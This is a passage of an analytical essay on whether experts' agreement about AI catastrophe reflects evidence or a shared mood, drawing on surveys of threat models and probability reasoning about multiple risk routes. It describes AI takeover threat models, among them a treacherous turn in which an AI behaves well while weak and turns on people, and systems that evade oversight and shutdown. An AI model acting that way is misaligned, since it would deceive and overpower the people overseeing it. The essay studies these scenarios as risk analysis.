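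His list comes to eight predictions before AI, if the interwar fear counts as one. Eight failures are weaker evidence against the ninth prediction than they seem. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a short record by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then dividing the first by the second. With no successes in eight trials, that gives the ninth prediction a 1 in 10 chance of coming true. The rule wrongly treats the predictions as repeated trials of the same thing, and global warming has not run its course. But it shows that a short run of failures isn't enough by itself to lower an estimate to one in a thousand. The record is also biased, because any society that survives long enough to count its predictions of extinction will find that they all failed. And some of the alarm may have helped to prevent the harm, since most wealthy countries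 made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s.

Ngo had drawn a different lesson from nuclear weapons a year before his exchange with Dai. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), a post on his blog Thinking Complete, he lists reasons people could have given for worrying before the bomb existed. They include both dangers in Dai's analogy, along with accidental explosions and political instability. He says a movement against the bomb in the 1930s could have been as divided as AI safety is now and still have been right to worry.

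Ngo and Landau-Taylor can both be right. Landau-Taylor accepts that nuclear weapons could kill a hundred million people, and denies only that this would end civilisation. A hundred million deaths is a catastrophe by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's threshold. So the danger behind the shifting mechanisms was real, and the mood, if there was one, made people overestimate it.

### How the arguments shifted after *Superintelligence*

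Ngo wrote his post after a conference where people's reasons for working on AI safety varied more than he had expected. He counted at least six distinct arguments. He reasoned that more arguments usually make a conclusion more likely, but when a field's reasons change and its conclusions don't, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition" (reasoning that serves a conclusion one already wants). He called the evidence weak.

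Four months later Tom Adamczewski, who had worked on the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a more detailed history, *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). It starts from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Adamczewski finds three features in the book's argument: the danger comes from misalignment, AI's abilities will probably jump suddenly, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely.

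The jump supports several steps of the argument. It lets one system get far enough ahead of every rival to take control of the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. It keeps engineers from learning by trial and error. It also makes possible a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it can win. If progress were gradual, people would presumably catch weaker systems trying clumsily to deceive them first.

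Adamczewski then describes the arguments that became prominent later. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that misalignment is dangerous even without the jump, because if AI systems with the wrong goals spread through the economy, human values will gradually stop shaping the future. Other writers relied on neither the jump nor misalignment and warned of misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes values. These later arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's. Adamczewski adds that the dangers unrelated to misalignment are "rarely existential in scale".

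He said it was often unclear which arguments had actually moved people to work on AI, though he did not accuse anyone of bad faith. He asked them to say which ones had, partly so that others could judge the case and choose between strategies.

Someone who suspects a shared mood can cite this history as support. The case that catastrophe was likely depended on the jump. When researchers began to doubt the jump, one might have expected them to worry less and perhaps turn to other problems. Instead, new and sketchier arguments appeared, and AI remained a priority.

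But the conclusion changed along with the arguments. Bostrom argued that existential catastrophe was likely. Christiano and Grace, as Adamczewski reads them, left open whether the harm they described counted as "existential", and the other writers mostly described something smaller. If a shared mood produced the same conclusion whatever the argument, the conclusion should not have weakened. The advice to work on AI did stay the same, which suggests attachment to a cause more than expectation of doom. But the advice can also be explained without that attachment. One reader of Adamczewski's history said their main reason was that AI will have an enormous impact and is worth steering well, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

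Other readers disputed what the shift meant. One suggested that people who feared misuse already existed in 2010, but the AI safety community did not yet count them as members. Suppose that in 2014 ten people all cite a sudden jump, and by 2019 thirty newcomers who fear misuse have joined them. The share who cite a jump falls from 100% to 25%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Adamczewski traced published arguments, so his history can't show whether any particular person replaced one reason with another.

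Another reader pointed out that many people who worried about a jump never thought it was likely. They worried because they thought it was possible and the stakes were enormous, so new doubts about it would reduce their concern without ending it. A third reader thought slower progress might not be enough to save us, because AI accidents could get worse for decades while countries argued bitterly over the remedy, with some banning research and others speeding it up. This reader was confident of safety only if the transition took about 200 years.

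Some of the arguments that looked new were also older. A reader of Ngo's post pointed to Yudkowsky's early proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Yudkowsky was treating people's present wishes as an unsafe guide years before anyone listed this as a separate argument.

### What a mood would predict

Whether people agree because of a shared mood or honest convergence, we would expect those with different threat models to reach the same conclusion, new arguments to keep appearing, and the conclusion to survive the failure of any one argument. People who hold the robust view count that last feature as a virtue. The two explanations differ more sharply over what happens to people's confidence.

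Suppose two independent arguments raise a researcher's estimate from 10% to 31%, as the two reports did for the listener. If one argument turns out to be worthless, she should drop to 18%, which is still higher than where she started. If a mood were driving her estimate, she would stay at 31% or soon find another argument to replace the one she had lost.

| What to look for | If a shared mood drives belief | If people follow separate evidence |
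|---|---|---|
| When new arguments appear | Mostly after old ones fail | Whether or not old ones are in trouble |
| Confidence after an argument fails | Stays where it was | Falls by about as much as the argument had added |
| Confidence across threat models | Much the same for every mechanism | Varies with the mechanism |
| Reassuring evidence | People explain it away | Some people lower their estimates |

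The timing of new arguments is the least reliable sign, because even an honest researcher who finds a flaw in her argument will look for other reasons to support her conclusion. A drop in confidence is harder to fake, at least for someone who has already stated a probability.

The same test applies to optimists. Someone might say that AI is safe because it is only a tool, then because companies will test it thoroughly, then because we can always switch it off. If that person's confidence never falls as each reassurance fails, the optimism also comes from a mood. May, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, thinks incentives mislead both camps, because AI's promoters profit from the hype, while intellectuals and artists whose livelihoods it threatens lower their standards for arguments against it. Barnett and colleagues have a company to defend, and many of their opponents have built careers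 on the danger. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Oldemburgo de Mello and others (2026), describes how attitudes to AI have become more than preferences. People with moralised attitudes may refuse to examine them, but this finding is about AI in general, not extinction.

### Recorded changes of mind

People's confidence that AI will cause catastrophe seems to vary with the mechanism they expect. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) contrasts Yudkowsky and Soares with the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone below 25% and calls himself a "boring moderate". The article traces part of the gap to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that an AI could go from harmless to dangerous within hours. People who expect slower change have more hope of correcting mistakes, so their threat model implies a lower estimate.

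A shared mood doesn't explain Yudkowsky's early views well. Samuel recounts that Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, and turned against it after studying how hard it would be to steer. He still thinks a well-aligned one would be desirable. By April 2022, Kraus reports, MIRI was announcing a strategy of "death with dignity", nominally as an April Fool's joke, on the grounds that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. In the 1879 thread, one participant said that Yudkowsky's views had changed little in 10 or 20 years. The critic thought that he had long warned of a significant risk but began arguing that catastrophe was highly probable only around the time deep learning emerged. If the critic is right, Yudkowsky is a poor example of someone whose confidence developed independently of modern AI.

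Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark also moved against his inclinations. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) describes himself as a former journalist "wired for skepticism". After a decade of watching new abilities emerge as computing power grew, he came to accept that AI will advance a long way quickly. Most of the threat models need that premise, but it doesn't imply any particular outcome.

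Others have become less worried. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* followed hundreds of responses to its writer's announcement that they were no longer an AI doomer. The writer gave up one part of the argument and defended another more firmly, as someone following arguments should. The researcher Ben Garfinkel still supports the cause but now claims less for it. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he favours the growth of AI safety research but wants the arguments "much more sussed out" before he would urge people to leave other good work for it.

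Some changes in concern cancel out. One participant in the 1879 thread became more hopeful about safety because of large language models, then more worried as companies began to train AI on long tasks by trial and error, and ended up about as concerned as before. Anyone who saw only the participant's overall level of concern might suppose that evidence had not affected it.

These cases show that some people's confidence responds to evidence, but not how many people this is true of. People who change their minds often write about it, so published accounts overrepresent them. Researchers who stop believing in the danger may also leave for other work, which biases the picture the other way, because those who remain look immovable even if everyone has reasoned honestly. To correct for both biases, someone would have to follow the same people for years, including those who leave, and repeatedly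 ask for their reasons as well as their estimates.

Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, has noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse, a pattern that could be mistaken for a shared mood. He says that someone hearing of such a risk for the first time can reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of leading to existential disaster by default. If 10% is a fair estimate, a complete analysis would lower it to almost zero nine times out of ten and raise it to near certainty once. Most well-understood risks will therefore look small, and the frightening ones will mostly be those that nobody has yet analysed. This would explain why fear of worldwide fallout faded as people learned how unevenly it spreads, and why researchers who worry about AI still describe the danger so differently. Someone who accepts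 this explanation should think her own 10% estimate will probably fall as people learn more, but she has no reason to lower it yet.

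## How much people who expect catastrophe disagree about its cause

Ana and Ben each have one threat model and reject the other's. Few real researchers are so single-minded, and both views of their agreement depend on how much their threat models differ. If nearly everyone who expected catastrophe had the same threat model, there would be no variety for one side to treat as a sign of robustness or for the other to attribute to a shared mood. Several surveys since 2020 provide evidence on this, though their questions and respondents differed.

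### The 2020 survey of safety researchers

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that the cause was each of five scenarios or something else. These probabilities are conditional on a catastrophe having happened, so a researcher who gave misuse 10% could still think the overall chance of a catastrophe from misuse was far lower.

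Three of the scenarios involve misalignment. The first, "Superintelligence", named after Bostrom's book, is the rapid takeover by a single system. In the second, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence and become catastrophic once they are capable enough. In the third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a robot policeman that is ordered to reduce the crime rate and responds by making crimes as hard as possible to report. The last two scenarios are war and deliberate misuse.

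The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Some respondents explained what they meant by "other", and most of those scenarios had never been described publicly.

Few respondents rated all five scenarios about equally likely, although these medians make it seem that they did. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, and 64% did so for at least three.

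### How similar medians can hide disagreement

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, so it doesn't show how far the other answers are from it. Suppose six researchers each give 50% to a different one of the six options and 10% to each of the other five. Every option then receives one answer of 50% and five of 10%, so its median is 10%. The six medians are the same even though each researcher thinks a different cause is most likely.

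The table compares this group with two others and with the real survey. The last row shows how far the answers are, on average, from the mean.

| For each option | Six people who rate all options equally | Six people with different favourites | Six people who each believe in only one option | The 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 17% | 10% | 0% | 10% to 20% |
| Mean | 17% | 17% | 17% | 15% to 25% |
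| Average distance from the mean | 0 points | 11 points | 28 points | 9 to 18 points |

The real answers look most like those of the people with favourites. Most respondents apparently took several scenarios seriously but disagreed about which deserved the most weight. Some of the spread may come from guesswork, because respondents had little confidence in their own numbers. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair dice roll), the median respondent rated their confidence at 2.

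The respondents did not divide neatly into people like Ana and people like Ben. The organisers found only weak correlations between favouring one scenario and favouring another. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a combined 50%, leaving the other 50% for war, misuse and everything else.

People worried slightly more about the dangers of their own field. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the unpublished full results, reports that people in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about AI systems that optimise for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 10% versus 15%. Specialists may know more about the dangers they study, or people may choose a field because of what they already fear. Either way, the gap is small compared with the differences between individuals, so most of the disagreement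 must have some other source.

The respondents also disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was. Their median estimate was about 10%, but individual estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%. Most thought the danger worth attention, which is unsurprising because they all worked on making AI safe.

The survey also defined its terms loosely, counting any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented, had anyone built one. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so. They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped, and advised people to treat the results only as "signposts".

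### AI researchers in general

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, and their survey answers show that a group can agree on a weak conclusion without agreeing on a mechanism. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics and about a tenth were safety researchers.

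Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 51% thought that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is a central step in Ana's threat model. Another 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. Since 77% and 35% add up to 112%, at least 12% of the experts must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people could always turn off such an AI.

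Forty-three percent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. By the same reasoning, at least 20% agreed both with that statement and that researchers should be concerned. Agreeing that the subject deserves concern is therefore weak evidence that someone expects a catastrophe.

The safety researchers were much more worried than the academics, but the two groups differed that much on only some beliefs about mechanism. Field scored agreement from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 on whether people overstate the risks, and academics averaged 3.3. The gap was similar on whether people can always turn AI off (1.3 against 2.9), but small on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge (3.7 against 3.4). The safety researchers seem to have agreed that a dangerous AI would be hard to stop more than they agreed on why it would be dangerous. This is only weak evidence,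 because the sample included only about ten of them.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a much larger survey in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024, 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online answered it. About 95% of the people invited did not complete it. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted these answers by hand into about 50 categories.

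Malicious use came first with 10.6% of answers. Alignment and control had 4.0%, the concentration of power 3.9% and existential risk 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3.4% figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. It does show that few AI researchers worry most about extinction, but a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they think could happen. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Someone could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which already exists.

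The categories also mix causes, such as malicious use, with outcomes, such as existential risk. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to create a deadly plague could belong in both. Ananya Karanam, the team's main coder, found that many respondents worried about misuse but few explained what kind they had in mind. The answers therefore can't show how many of these people share Ben's threat model and how many were thinking of fraud or students cheating.

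### Specialists in AI's risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that 272 experts on the harms of AI made in late 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts estimated the chance that it would lead to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own.

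The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons. But the definition of this risk covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures, so Ana and Ben could both give it a high estimate and still disagree about the cause. The next highest, at 21.0%, was for cyberattacks and weapons, which does require people to use AI deliberately.

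Each expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, yet 73% left them out of their top three. In their probability estimates, the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. Misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power were among the risks they disagreed about most, and Saeri and colleagues suggest that these are hard to estimate because they have no historical record.

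Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. High averages for many risks might mean that most experts accept many threat models, or that each group of specialists is alarmed about its own subject. The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and nobody can calculate that chance from the separate averages because the risks overlap.

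Leaders of work on existential risk agree more closely that the danger is large. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, so all 59 thought the chance non-negligible, but they disagreed about whether catastrophe was likely. The question did not mention AI, although many of the comments did.

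The organisers asked which causes deserved more effort, not which was most probable. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on people using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. Opinion leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. These answers don't show that Ben's threat model has overtaken Ana's, because people can want more work on a danger because others neglect it, and one respondent gave that reason. Before answering, some attendees had also read memos that urged more attention to human takeover.

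These surveys can't be combined into one estimate or used to show a trend. The median for catastrophe was about 10% among the safety researchers of 2020 and 25% among the summit's leaders in 2026, but the two groups answered different questions. Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, though humanity would easily survive one. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers, which could skew some samples more than others.

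### Rejecting a threat model or ranking it lower

None of these surveys included a question on whether people reject other people's threat models or only think them less likely than their own. The 2020 survey comes closest, but its conditional probabilities can make people seem to disagree about a route when they don't. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and attributes a tenth of that risk to misuse. Another puts the chance at 10% and attributes half of it to misuse. Both think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe from misuse. They differ only about the other routes, but the second researcher's conditional probability for misuse is five times the first's.

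The same problem affects apparent changes of mind. In 2020, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. They may have found a flaw in the argument for it or come to think another catastrophe would happen first.

People may also give a route a low number because they examined it and found it implausible, or because they haven't thought much about it. Only the first reason is evidence against the route. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett partly dealt with this by asking people not to rate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

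Some respondents reject Ana's threat model outright in their written answers and hold a different one. When Field asked about the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one expert said it was the belief that the risk comes from rogue AI, when the real danger was slow damage to society from things like fake news and inequality. Another was more worried about "evil corporations" than evil AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, one researcher dismissed the fear of a superintelligent AI going rogue and worried about people using much more stupid AI for their own benefit. A few selected quotations can't show how common such respondents are.

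In November 2026, in the newest study to collect both a probability and a cause, Kauk asked 241 language models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and which of four causes would be most important. The median probability was 10%, and 88% of answers gave rogue AI as the main cause. Almost none gave malicious use. The models' probability estimates varied far less than those of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey. The middle 90% of estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models and from 0% to 70% for the researchers. But Kauk warns that the models were probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys of experts. Each model could also choose only one cause, so its answer doesn't show whether it ruled out the other three.

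Researchers could add two survey questions to find out whether people reject a route to catastrophe or just rank it below others. They could first ask how probable each route would be if all the others were blocked, so that a low answer couldn't just mean that another route seemed likelier. They could then ask anyone who gave a route almost no chance which step in the argument for it fails. Ben might answer that misaligned takeover is impossible because engineers will solve the problem, or that it is quite possible but a dictator will probably take over first.

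## Whether more routes to catastrophe make catastrophe more probable

Suppose a listener has estimated how probable catastrophe would be by each route if all the others were blocked. She still has to work out the chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe. She can do this from her own estimates, without addressing the separate problem of how to combine the estimates of people who disagree.

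*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the basic rule. If any one of several conditions is enough to cause a disaster, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition, and no more probable than the sum of the conditions' probabilities. An extra route therefore never makes catastrophe less probable, but it may add almost nothing to the probability.

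### Five routes of 5% each

Suppose there are five routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. Out of 1,000 possible futures, each route leads to catastrophe in 50. If no two routes do so in the same future, 250 futures end in catastrophe and the total is 25%. If the routes are independent, some futures include catastrophe by two or more routes, and adding the five chances would count those futures more than once. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%, so the total is about 22.6%. If the five always occur together, they share the same 50 futures and the total is 5%.

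Two routes can be present in the same future, even though humanity can go extinct only once. A dictator might use AI to take over, for example, in a future where a misaligned system would otherwise have taken over a year later. The listener can add the five figures if 5% is the chance that a route actually causes the catastrophe, but she has to allow for overlap if it is the chance that the route would cause a catastrophe with the others blocked.

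Routes can also depend on a shared condition. Suppose all five need the same condition, which has a 25% chance of holding, and each route then has a 20% chance, independently of the others. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, because 20% of 25% is 5%. The total is:

25% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 25% × 67.2% = 16.8%

The condition holds in 250 of the 1,000 futures. Humanity avoids all five routes in about 82 of those and suffers a catastrophe in the other 168.

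| How the five routes are related | Chance of catastrophe | If someone blocks one route |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 25% | 20% |
| They are independent | 22.6% | 18.5% |
| They share a condition and are otherwise independent | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| They always occur together | 5% | 5% |

A shared condition limits how much additional routes can raise the probability of catastrophe. Twenty independent routes of 5% each would give a total of 64%. If all twenty need the same condition, and that condition has a 25% chance of holding, the total is just under 25%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 25%. The condition is also the best place to intervene. With five such routes, blocking one lowers the risk from 16.8% to 14.8%, while halving the chance of the condition lowers it to 8.4%.

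News about the condition affects every route at once. If the listener learns that it holds, each route's chance rises from 5% to 20%, and the total rises to 67%. Ana and Ben would become much more worried on the same day, although they disagree about the mechanism. Anyone who accepted the same figures should react the same way, so their reaction need not come from a shared mood.

### Conditions that real threat models share

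Most threat models require somebody to build very capable AI. A partial exception is the one in which terrorists need only modest help from AI to make a disease.

The threat models also require society to fail to respond, either because governments and companies miss the danger or because they can't act together in time. This failure is more likely on some routes than on others. Gradual disempowerment would give people years to notice and object, while a rapid takeover might give them days. For the catastrophe to be existential, people must also be unable to recover afterwards.

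The removal test, in which the listener supposes that one threat model is wrong and checks how that affects another, can help her find these conditions. It can also uncover facts that make two routes less likely to occur together. Ana's catastrophe requires an AI system that doesn't obey its operators, and Ben's requires one that does. Suppose the shared condition holds and engineers have an even chance of making AI obedient. If they fail, Ana's route has a 40% chance, and if they succeed, Ben's does. Each route still has a 20% chance once the condition holds, but the two can't occur together. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 10%, compared with 9% if the routes were independent given the condition. Ana and Ben's disagreement about engineering gives a listener who takes both dangers seriously slightly more reason for concern.

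### Four ways to survive

Other writers start by listing the ways humanity could survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, consider an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They describe four main ways in which one of the premises could turn out to be false:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
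- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Catastrophe therefore requires all four layers to fail. They consider the next few thousand years, and their definition of destruction includes near-extinction and the loss of people's power to make meaningful choices.

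Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four chances of failure to find the chance of destruction. They illustrate the method with imaginary people who disagree about how likely each layer is to work, given that the earlier layers have failed.

| Who is estimating | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
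| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the pessimist's chance of working, but the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Moderate disagreements about each layer can therefore produce a much larger disagreement about the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues still think a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus works gets the risk down to 5% only by also giving alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of working if both plateaus fail.

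Technical plateau corresponds to one of the shared conditions. Cappelen and colleagues define a plateau strongly enough to rule out both a rogue AI and terrorists who use AI to destroy humanity, so this first layer blocks Ana's route and much of Ben's at once.

### How the layers depend on one another

In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues explain why each estimate must assume that the earlier layers have failed. They imagine someone stranded on a desert island and two companies that might each send a rescue boat. Calculating the chance of rescue requires estimating how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not, because a storm that kept the first boat in port would probably keep the second there too.

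It is easy to agree with this and still use the wrong numbers. Suppose humanity is equally likely to turn out competent or careless, and each of four layers has a 20% chance of failing if humanity is competent and an 80% chance if it is careless. Each layer's overall chance of failing is then 50%. Multiplying four 50% chances together gives 6.25%, the moderate optimist's answer, but the true chance that all four fail is 20.6%, more than three times as high. Each failure is evidence that humanity is careless, so the chance that the next layer fails rises from 50% to 68%, then 76%, then 79%. The correct calculation multiplies these four figures.

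Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to their four layers as "structurally independent", which may be too strong. They think a ban would be hard to achieve because AI developers are in a race that none of them can stop alone, and the same race could make developers less willing to pay for alignment and oversight.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, find this kind of dependence even within the alignment layer. They examined seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several techniques at once. One condition is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept the drawbacks of safety, which often include worse performance. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if they are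 independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

When routes to catastrophe tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than if they were independent, so someone who lists routes and wrongly assumes independence will overstate the risk. The same assumption leads her to understate the risk if she has listed protections that tend to fail together, because the chance that all of them fail is higher than if they were independent.

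### Hanania's reasons to doubt catastrophe

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the political commentator Richard Hanania also considers many ways humanity might survive, but he reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He argues that sceptics need to be right about only one of their objections. If there are ten objections and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 89%. The case against catastrophe can then be strong even if each objection is weak on its own.

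He gives eight such reasons, with probabilities he admits he made up. The most probable, at 35% each, are that AI research will stagnate indefinitely and that people are mistaken about what intelligence is. He gives a 30% chance to alignment turning out to be easy. The least probable, at 10% each, are that AI will be benevolent, that it will find humans worth keeping around, and that powerful AI systems will hold one another in check. Together the eight reasons give an 88% chance that people who expect catastrophe are wrong.

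Hanania acknowledges that some of his reasons overlap. He thinks the claim that AI won't seek power unless someone programs it to may describe just one way for alignment to be easy. The claim that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns is also close to the claim that people misunderstand intelligence. Counting each pair once, at the higher of its two probabilities, raises the chance of catastrophe from 12% to about 22%. He replies that there are more ways to divide the arguments than to combine them, so spelling out every way of solving alignment would make catastrophe look less likely. But dividing 30% among several ways of solving alignment should leave the total at 30%. The total should rise only if he thinks of a way that his original estimate left out.

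His reasons are also mostly objections to misaligned AI in particular, so the 12% leaves out much of the danger from misuse.

Even taken as it stands, Hanania's 12% is more than twice the 5% that Cappelen and colleagues consider significant. He reduces it to 4% only by estimating something different, the probability both that AI will end humanity and that people could do something about it. He thinks even 4% is high enough to justify work on the problem, and he disagrees mainly with people who think catastrophe is more likely than not.

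### One event described in two ways

One reader of Hanania's post objected that the same method could prove the opposite, because AI could kill everyone in many ways, each with some probability, and humanity would have to escape them all. Soares's argument that ruin is likely has this form.

The same probabilities can be described as a list of routes to catastrophe or as a series of protections against it. In the example with a shared condition, catastrophe is 16.8% likely. Described as a list of routes, it happens if any one of five things happens, which makes it sound hard to avoid. Described as a series of protections, it happens only if two layers both fail. The first layer works if the shared condition does not hold, which has a 75% chance. If the condition does hold, the second layer works when humanity avoids all five routes anyway, which has a 32.8% chance. The chance that both layers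 fail is therefore 25% times 67.2%, or 16.8%. Since both descriptions fit the same probabilities, neither can be evidence about how dangerous AI is.

People really disagree when they claim that one item on a list is enough by itself to ruin humanity or keep it safe. Soares thinks it would be ruinous if the managers of the leading AI organisation could not tell real solutions from fake ones. Hanania thinks humanity would be safe if AI research stagnated. If both happened, humanity couldn't be both ruined and safe, so at least one claim needs a condition. Soares's probably does, since bad managers are much less dangerous if nobody can build a powerful system.

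Some of Hanania's reasons also need further conditions to rule out catastrophe. AI systems holding one another in check would make a takeover harder but not impossible, and diminishing returns to intelligence might still leave an AI with an advantage large enough to matter. Such reasons lower the chance of catastrophe without bringing it to zero, so his formula overstates their effect. The listener can avoid this problem by asking how likely catastrophe would be if the reason were true.

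### What happens when people split a vague fear

Suppose the listener first puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Somebody then shows her five routes to one, and she gives each a 5% chance because that seems modest. If she treats the routes as independent, the chance of at least one leading to catastrophe is 22.6%. She may have learned something if the list included a route she had never considered, but she may have more than doubled her estimate just because the question was split into five parts.

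Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more probable when its description lists specific ways it could happen. For example, people tend to think a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more probable than one from "natural causes", although the two are the same. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that this happens because people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Conversely, spelling out the alternatives to an event makes it seem less probable.

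Even experts can judge a hypothesis more likely when it is split into parts. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced staff of large accounting firms were given information about a client. Splitting one hypothesis into four that were together equivalent to it more than doubled the probability the auditors gave it. But splitting a hypothesis doesn't always raise people's estimates, and naming only atypical examples can lower them.

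Forecasts about politics show the same problem. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%. When he divided the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns, the probabilities added up to 158% on average. They reached 209% among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and had been the better forecasters. Even after the totals were rescaled to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were less accurate than before. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar danger when experts imagined how history might have gone differently. This could loosen their fixed views, but the more effort they put into it,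 the more likely they were to give too much probability to too many scenarios.

These findings apply to both sides of the debate, since a list of five routes probably makes readers think catastrophe more likely, and Hanania's list of eight reasons probably makes them think it less likely. The listener can check whether she is prone to this effect by splitting one of her own routes. If she gave misuse 5%, and now gives 5% each to misuse by terrorists and by dictators, she should be able to say what she has learned that justifies the higher total.

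### Why one detailed story understates the risk

Someone worried about inflated totals may underestimate the risk if he accepts none of it until he hears one detailed story of how the catastrophe would happen. Adding details to a story makes it less probable, and disproving one story doesn't rule out the others. In the example with a shared condition, a sceptic who considers only one route will estimate the risk at 5% when the total is 16.8%. If he also insists on knowing which laboratory, which weapon and which year, his estimate may be close to zero.

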